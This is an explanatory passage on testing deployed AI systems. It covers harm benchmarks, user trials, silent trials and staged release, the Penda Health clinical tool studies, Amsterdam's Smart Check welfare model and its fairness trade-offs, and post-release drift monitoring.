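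Many benchmarks measure harm indirectly, for example by how often a model refuses requests. Refusing to tell a worried parent about the signs of self-harm would improve a model's score on such a test. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

Most of the benchmarks (79%) mainly report the share of tests a model passes, with no account of how common each kind of request is in real use. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

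estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They applied the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using records of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But self-harm accounted for only 0.05% of real requests, compared with 5.93% for sexual content. The formula therefore gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 91,000 requests and one unrefused sexual content request in every 111, which is roughly 800 times as frequent. The paper reports a lower rate for sexual content, about one in 830, which does not follow from its formula and inputs.

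The correction assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which nobody has established. It also leaves out severity. One answer that helps someone hurt themselves may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories, so a developer has to decide how much worse it is before comparing the two risks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

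## Trials with real users and live cases

An AI system that does well on benchmarks or other stored data may still fail in use because people leave out information it needs, ignore good advice, trust bad advice or change their routine. For example, a nurse used to a sepsis alert might check less often on patients who have not set it off. Testers can only find such problems by letting people use the system, and they can limit the danger by introducing it gradually.

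### The ladder of exposure

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases but the people making decisions cannot see its output. A pilot puts the system into limited real use, where its output affects people. In a staged release, the deployer adds users or loosens supervision step by step.

| Step | What it can detect | Risk to people | What should allow the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Conversations that fail even with a cooperative user | None directly | No serious failures in the planned scenarios |
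| Recruited users with invented cases | Missing information and misunderstood advice | Distress, or wrong advice remembered later | Users do at least as well as with their usual sources |
| Silent trial | Errors on live data, too many alerts, slow software | Loss of privacy, and warnings that nobody sees | Accuracy and alert numbers within the limits in the test plan |
| Supervised pilot | Ignored alerts and changed routines | Wrong advice that the supervisor misses | Staff use the system as intended and catch its errors |
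| Randomised trial | Whether the system changes outcomes | Harm from the system, or from going without it | A benefit large enough to justify any remaining risk |
| Staged release | Rare faults, and problems in groups the trials left out | The same as in a pilot, for more people | Error rates and complaints within limits at each stage |

Organisations often combine or skip steps. A city that scores welfare applications, as Amsterdam did in a pilot, may never run a randomised trial.

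### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

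The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

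| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's 47% comes from The Decoder, a technology news site.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 people added more later. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results when given the full text.

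Participants also left the relevant condition out of their final answer in about half of the conversations where the model had named one. This is partly understandable, because the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The models' advice was inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

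Tests without real users did not predict these failures. Users sometimes scored below 20% even when the model they used scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions. Simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best course of action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

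### What newer models change

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their percentages do not describe today's chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with members of the public and newer models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, and compared exam-style questions with messages written the way patients write. Language models generated its 17 scenarios under a physician's direction, so it cannot show what real patients would leave out or ignore.

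*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) has a similar limit. In its tests of an emergency triage tool, GPT-5.2 ran the tool, played the patient and served as the automated grader, though human raters also assessed 40 cases. A simulated patient may describe symptoms in terms that another copy of the same model handles well. The hard cases on which Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 83% also used simulated patients.

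Simulations seem weakest at showing who will have trouble. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, where the size of an effect depends on something else, such as a person's age. Language models also often produced larger effects than people did.

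People with relevant training can benefit greatly from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a good suggestion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models outperformed a control group but did worse than the models alone on many tests. A developer should therefore test a product with the people who will use it. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of Bean's co-authors, compared such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

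### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) adds ordinary users to scripted and adversarial tests of the same product. *Reality Check* (2025) calls this field testing, in which people are observed using a system under semi-controlled conditions over several sessions. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the ARIA pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Testers asked about a television series without wanting spoilers, or planned a meal or a trip. These tasks are harmless substitutes for more dangerous ones. For example, a chatbot that gives away the end of a series might also give away private information.

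Seven annotators graded 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into risk scores from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest) and published three examples.

| | Scripted prompts | Adversarial testers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

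The trip planner and the television guide looked safer in the scripted test than they were with ordinary users, while the meal planner looked riskier. One scripted prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a barbecue would request. The scores can be compared only within a row and, according to *Branching Out* (2025), leave out measurement uncertainty, so small differences may mean nothing.

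Users can also miss faults. For the trip planner, ordinary users' answers produced a risk score of 1.67, while annotators' grades of the same kind of session produced 3.06. Travellers may not notice a false detail until they reach the station. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to take the trip, but nobody checked whether they went. NIST does not intend ARIA for certification or oversight, as its *ARIA Program Overview* explains, so a company cannot use a good score as proof that its product is safe.

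### Silent trials

A silent trial uses today's patients, records and software, which a stored dataset may not match. It also measures accuracy more fairly than live use, because nobody sees the alerts and so they cannot change the outcome. In live use, when staff respond to a sepsis alert, early treatment may stop the patient from ever meeting the criteria for sepsis, and a correct alert then counts as a false one.

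A silent trial cannot show whether staff would follow a tool's advice, because they don't see it. To test this, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, showed a tool's warnings to half of its clinicians and silently recorded the warnings for the other half, so it could compare how often each group left a problem uncorrected.

### AI Consult in Nairobi clinics

The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns and a yellow bell for moderate ones. For a serious concern, it shows a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

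*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, then graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

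| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

Live use revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so advice arrived too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many of them unresolved as clinicians who could not see them.

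Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which could easily be chance, compared with 13% afterwards. A hospital that bought the same software without the coaching might therefore get much less from it.

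The physicians graded only the notes from visits, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could improve the grades more than the care. They agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.22 to 0.29. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had no follow-up answer for about 60% of patients. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians.

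### A trial of patients' outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of the same researchers began a trial at Penda's clinics to test whether the AI system improved patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

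After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that there were about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded work, as reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI group. Some patients may also have benefited a lot. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. But most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever care they receive, so average outcomes have little room to improve.

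Rare outcomes also require very large trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change from rate *p₁* to rate *p₂*, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, the researchers would have needed about 11,000 patients per group, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. They had fewer than 4,700 per group. They estimate that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to measure effects on hospital admissions and deaths.

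In this trial too, clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed 57%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. It also took place in a single private urban network with regular audits, and clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could share ideas. Public clinics with less support might see larger benefits or worse problems.

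### Staged release in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot lasts one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Supervision loosens in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

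| Patients | Physician's role | Highest serious error rate compatible with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three, with 95% confidence. An error rate of 3% might be tolerable for a mild skin cream that a physician can stop within days, but not for a blood thinner. The number of patients alone therefore doesn't justify moving to the next stage. The deployer should set a maximum error rate for each stage, and a rule for returning to closer supervision if the system exceeds that rate.

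The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error, but a physician who has approved 99 sensible prescriptions may check the next one less carefully. A second physician could test for this by prescribing for some of the same patients without seeing the system's choice. If 500 people signed up within a fortnight, the physician would stop reviewing every case before many skin reactions had appeared, so each step should also depend on completed follow-up.

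Some groups will be too small to judge. Certain acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and if only ten of the first 500 patients were pregnant, ten correct decisions would still be compatible with an error rate of about 26% in that group. The physician could keep approving those prescriptions in advance while supervision loosened for everyone else. Random weekly checks also find uncommon faults slowly. A sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of prescriptions, so it makes sense to check more of the riskier cases.

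### Consent and the right to opt out

A pilot is real use for the people in it, even where the law treats it more lightly. US federal rules, for example, exempt some pilots from their usual safeguards. The two studies at Penda handled consent differently. In the first, an ethics committee decided that patients did not need to give separate consent, because the tool was part of a planned rollout and the researchers used routine records without names. Patients only had to agree to Penda's general form, which covers research use of their data and follow-up calls. Those who refused could keep their records out of the study but might still see a clinician using AI Consult.

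In the later trial, patients gave written consent before the consultation. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined, which suggests that asking for consent need not make a trial impractical. But requiring consent can exclude the people most at risk. This trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, could not consent because of impaired mental capacity, or could not be contacted afterwards.

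A right to opt out is of little use if the alternative is much worse. A patient who refuses an AI-assisted visit should not have to wait a week longer, and a job applicant should be able to ask for a human reader without the recruiter learning of the request. Deployers should also record how many people opt out and which groups they belong to, because if most older patients leave a pilot, its results won't show how well the system works for them.

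### Harm from the tests themselves

Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, so the person told to lie down in a dark room did not actually have a brain haemorrhage. But that person could still remember the advice during a real headache, so researchers should correct dangerous answers before participants leave. Invented cases also lack the fear and urgency of real illness. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic tests only after a system succeeds with invented cases.

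Silent trials create a different problem, because a hidden warning may be right. Withholding warnings is reasonable while nobody knows whether they help, but it is harder to defend if the system flags a patient in immediate danger. An independent clinician could watch the most serious warnings and step in, though this would make the comparison slightly less reliable. Penda's team reviewed reports of harm in the group without the tool to see whether a hidden warning might have prevented it. Such a review helps future patients, but it happens after the harm has occurred.

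Pressure to use a system can also cause harm. Penda ranked clinicians by how many red warnings they left unresolved, which probably helped reduce errors. But in the later trial, the expert panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinician who wants a better ranking may follow one of these flawed warnings, or reword the notes until the warning disappears. A safer ranking would count only warnings that a reviewer had confirmed.

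## A full case: Amsterdam's screening of welfare applications

Amsterdam's Smart Check went through consultation, impact assessments, a silent trial and a pilot before the city cancelled it in 2023. The city gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and test results for different groups of applicants. Independent evaluations of deployed AI in public services are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. Smart Check is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare the views of the people consulted, the test results and the officials' decisions.

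### Aims and design

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the city's investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

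The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' first review of applications. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find real errors in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients may have to repay money they should not have received. Officials also had in mind a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of child care benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

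Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up separate contributions from each input, so staff could see which inputs had raised a score. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided inputs such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. But *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that a model can still discriminate through inputs that look neutral. The number of registered addresses, for example, could differ between recent migrants and people who grew up in the city.

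The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. City staff had labelled which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had wrongly found fault with one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The cases were also unusual because more than half were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

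### Approval and objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. It then went further than most Dutch public bodies and consulted the people the project would affect. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who worked on such systems in the Netherlands and found that citizens were absent from every stage.

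The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The table lists the council's objections, as recorded in the city's account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam, alongside what the city did.

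| Objection | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Treating year of birth and similar characteristics as signs of fraud is discriminatory | Removed age and other potentially discriminatory inputs, and reduced the number of inputs |
| Processing so much personal data is disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent | Took more care to show that it used the data responsibly, but kept the plan to score every application |
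| The city uses algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control | Listed the model on a public register in spring 2023, but told city council members about the pilot only in the month it was due to start |
| The project should end | Refused |

The Participation Council stopped engaging with the project after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council's members would ever have supported Smart Check, because they feared another scandal. The consultation improved the design, but it was tokenism on Arnstein's ladder because the city kept the power to decide.

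### Four measures of fairness

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, were poor. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

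Whether a model looks biased depends on how the tester measures bias. The figures below show what the first model would do with 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants like those in the test data. They are calculated from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published, and rounding causes small differences in the totals.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
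| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

Each of the four measures below answers a different question about these people. The calculations are for the Dutch group.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | How much of the group does the model flag? | 346 ÷ 1,000 | 34.58% | 53.04% |
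| False discovery rate | How many of the flags are wrong? | 137 ÷ 346 | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 137 ÷ 1,000 | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | How many of the people not worth investigating does the model flag? | 137 ÷ 530 | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch person is more likely to be a mistake, but it looks harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. Its defenders and critics could therefore both cite correct figures. Among people whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

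Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. A needless investigation can be frightening, and the city wanted every group to carry the same share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than their effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city needs only the number of wrong flags and the size of each group, and doesn't have to find out how many unflagged people should have been investigated.

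However, wrongly flagging an equal share of each group does not mean equal risk for people whose applications are in order. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would flag about 26% of the Dutch applicants not worth investigating and 34% of the non-Dutch ones, because such applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

### What the impossibility result rules out

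The base rate in the test data, meaning the share of applications worth investigating, was 47.0% for Dutch applicants and 59.7% for non-Dutch ones. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of cases worth investigating that it misses). *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the two exceptions, which are equal base rates and perfect prediction. The reason is an equation that links the three rates to the base rate *p*, here rearranged from Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*:

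false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose that in both groups a third of the flags were wrong and the model missed half of the cases worth investigating. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 22% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones. Changing the model would not remove this gap as long as the developers kept the other two rates equal.

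Two of the measures that Amsterdam considered also conflict directly:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p)

If *p* differs between the groups, they can have the same false positive share and the same false positive rate only if the model never flags anyone wrongly. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), the groups can have equal flagging rates and equal error rates only if their base rates are equal or the model has no predictive value.

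Reducing bias on one measure does not always increase it on another, contrary to Lighthouse Reports' comparison of the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. If the city had cancelled 35% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, the gap in flagging rates would have disappeared, the gap in false positive rates would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to about 3, and the gap in false positive shares would have shrunk from 4 points to about 2. The false discovery rates would not have changed. However, the city would have missed another 124 cases worth investigating per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and a lottery based on nationality would itself be discriminatory.

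*Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that a model can catch exactly the same share of cases worth investigating in each group and also have exactly the same false discovery rate, if the false positive rates are allowed to differ. Bell and colleagues tested five real datasets and found that many models come close to equality on all three rates in the equation, even when base rates differ moderately. A city therefore has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, and on which measures. In its handbook, Amsterdam tells developers to agree on these limits with stakeholders, because there is no accepted method for setting them.

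All of these calculations depend on the labels being correct. If staff had been quicker to find fault with migrants' applications in the past, that bias would account for some of the difference in base rates and some of the flags that the city counted as correct.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct the bias. They used a technique called reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. In its standard form, each case gets this weight:

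weight = number of such cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual number

Suppose the training data contained 1,000 people with a Western nationality, 450 of them worth investigating, and 1,000 with a non-Western nationality, 600 of them worth investigating. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 525 people worth investigating.

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
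|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 525 ÷ 450 = 1.17 | 525 ÷ 600 = 0.88 |
| Not worth investigating | 475 ÷ 550 = 0.86 | 475 ÷ 400 = 1.19 |

After weighting, 52.5% of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model gains less from inputs that only reveal nationality. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted the weights in the same directions.

At first the reweighting seemed to work. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning joined the project after the reweighting and took the result as grounds to continue.

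The correction covered only nationality. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The gap between full-time parents and people without children, which already put parents at a disadvantage, also widened. The city did not notice this because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. It had reason to do so, since an older scorecard it had used to assess welfare applicants counted parenthood as a risk factor.

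Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such bias is hard to detect because small groups provide few errors to compare. If a city divides 1,600 applicants by gender, nationality and parenthood into eight groups, each has an average of 200 people. If the model wrongly flags 10% of applicants, that leaves an average of only about 20 errors per group.

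### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The published accounts differ on the dates. According to the joint feature, officials set March as the starting date. Lighthouse Reports' technical account gives June to August, the city's account gives April to August, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city supplied, gives April to July.

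The feature and Lighthouse Reports also disagree about whether the pilot allowed a comparison with caseworkers. According to the feature, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry may explain the disagreement. An employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, and staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. People therefore looked at the applications, but perhaps not independently of the model, in which case the pilot had no proper human baseline.

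The journalists found that the model failed on both of the city's main criteria. It mostly led to more investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The city reports more favorable results. In its final evaluation, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. For privacy reasons, Lighthouse Reports never saw individual applicants' records. The city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

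An inconclusive result on bias is plausible with so few applicants. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the relative difference would be the same, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in 30. Either way, the city could not assume that the reweighting had made the model fair.

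Lighthouse Reports suggests that investigations rose because the threshold was too low, as the training data contained a far higher share of cases worth investigating than real applications do. If only 7% of applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a risk of less than 10% after correcting for the base rate. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Reweighting removes a pattern found in old cases, so it may overcorrect if new applicants do not follow that pattern.

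### Cancellation and cost

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

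The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on staff and development, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been realistic, the model would have paid for itself in less than three months. But Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city council member, asked what else the money could have bought, such as more staff to contact residents in person.

The Participation Council did not last long either. On 24 January 2024 the city council withdrew the ordinance that had established it. The official notice from Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) says an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, and that the city would consult organisations representing recipients while preparing a new one. The notice does not mention Smart Check.

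### Whether the process worked

There is a good case that the testing worked. The silent trial revealed bias before the model could affect anyone, the pilot showed that the correction had not held, and an elected official stopped the project after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, used a welfare fraud model without ever testing whether it flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's openness also allowed journalists to find the problem with parents that the city's own analysis had missed. But the pilot may have harmed some people by putting them through an investigation they would otherwise have avoided.

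Critics reply that the city could have stopped 20 months earlier, when the Participation Council told it to. Members had warned about discrimination, and the city eventually cancelled the project because it could not rule discrimination out. But they did not predict exactly what happened, since the model in the pilot was harsher on Dutch nationals than on migrants. If the city had stopped in March 2022, it also would not have run the tests that revealed its caseworkers' bias.

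The Participation Council's stronger argument did not depend on the results of the bias tests. Its members thought it was wrong to score every applicant in order to find a small number of frauds, and a model with identical error rates for every group would still have scored everyone. IJmker thought this was a political question that the city's protocols had obscured, and the city had been working on Smart Check for years by the time she and her colleagues heard about it. If elected members had voted before development began, the objection would have had a proper hearing, whatever the outcome.

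Others point out that cancelling the model left the city with caseworkers whose screening was also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that returning to the old process was also a decision. According to the city, Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. No test of 1,600 applications could provide that certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met that standard either.

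By the journalists' figures, the model caused more investigations without finding errors more reliably, which was reason enough to stop using it even if it had been no more biased than the staff. But the city now had evidence that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and it could have acted on that without any AI. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

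## Monitoring, complaints and incident reports after release

Amsterdam's correction for bias worked on old applications but failed on new ones. A system can fail in the same way years after a successful launch, because its test results describe the people, staff and software in place when it was tested. Ongoing monitoring is mainly meant to detect drift, which is any change in the data, the users or the world that makes earlier results unreliable.

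### What can change

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs | A hospital begins to admit older patients |
| The base rate | More patients develop sepsis in winter |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | A new treatment makes a once alarming blood result less dangerous |
| The model | The supplier releases a new version |
| The users | Nurses stop reading alerts after too many false ones |
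| The uses | A recruiter uses a hiring tool to choose whom to make redundant |

Statisticians have names for the first three. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) collects examples from health care. A model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration raised more false alarms over time, and a smaller share of its alerts were correct. Clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. In one analysis, 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a new software version after authorisation, so many hospitals are no longer running the software that the regulator reviewed.

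### Testing whether the data have changed

Clinicians often check a model by hand, now and then, and look only at its average performance. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to run formal tests with known error rates instead. They separate two questions. One is whether the data have changed since testing. The other is whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital can tolerate. Each test starts from a hypothesis that nothing is wrong:

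data: old distribution = new distribution

performance: old performance − new performance ≤ largest tolerable fall

A hospital can run the data test within days because it needs only the inputs. The performance test requires confirmation of which patients had the condition, and that can take months.

One common measure of change in the data is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into bands, compares each band's share of people at testing with its share now, and adds up the results:

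PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Age | Share at testing | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 34 to 69 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Over 69 | 30% | 45% | 0.061 |

The total PSI is about 0.135. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is large, so this hospital should look more closely. But the rule ignores sample size. With only 50 patients spread evenly over ten bands, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.2.

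A change in the data does not always affect a model's performance. The study of three hospitals that broke down sepsis alerts by age found that, among patients without sepsis, the model raised false alarms for 1% of the youngest group, 9% of the middle group and 32% of the oldest. At those rates, the change in the table would raise the overall false alarm rate from about 14% to 19%, even though the rate within each age group stayed the same. The model would also catch a larger share of sepsis cases, because it is more sensitive in older patients. If false alarms had been equally common at every age, a change with the same PSI would not have affected the overall false alarm rate.

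A model can also get worse while its inputs look the same, which is called pure concept drift. The PSI then stays near zero, so a hospital that tracks only its inputs would miss the decline.

### Testing whether performance has fallen

Suppose a system caught 80% of true cases before release, and the hospital wants to know if its sensitivity has fallen to 70%. The number of true cases it needs is

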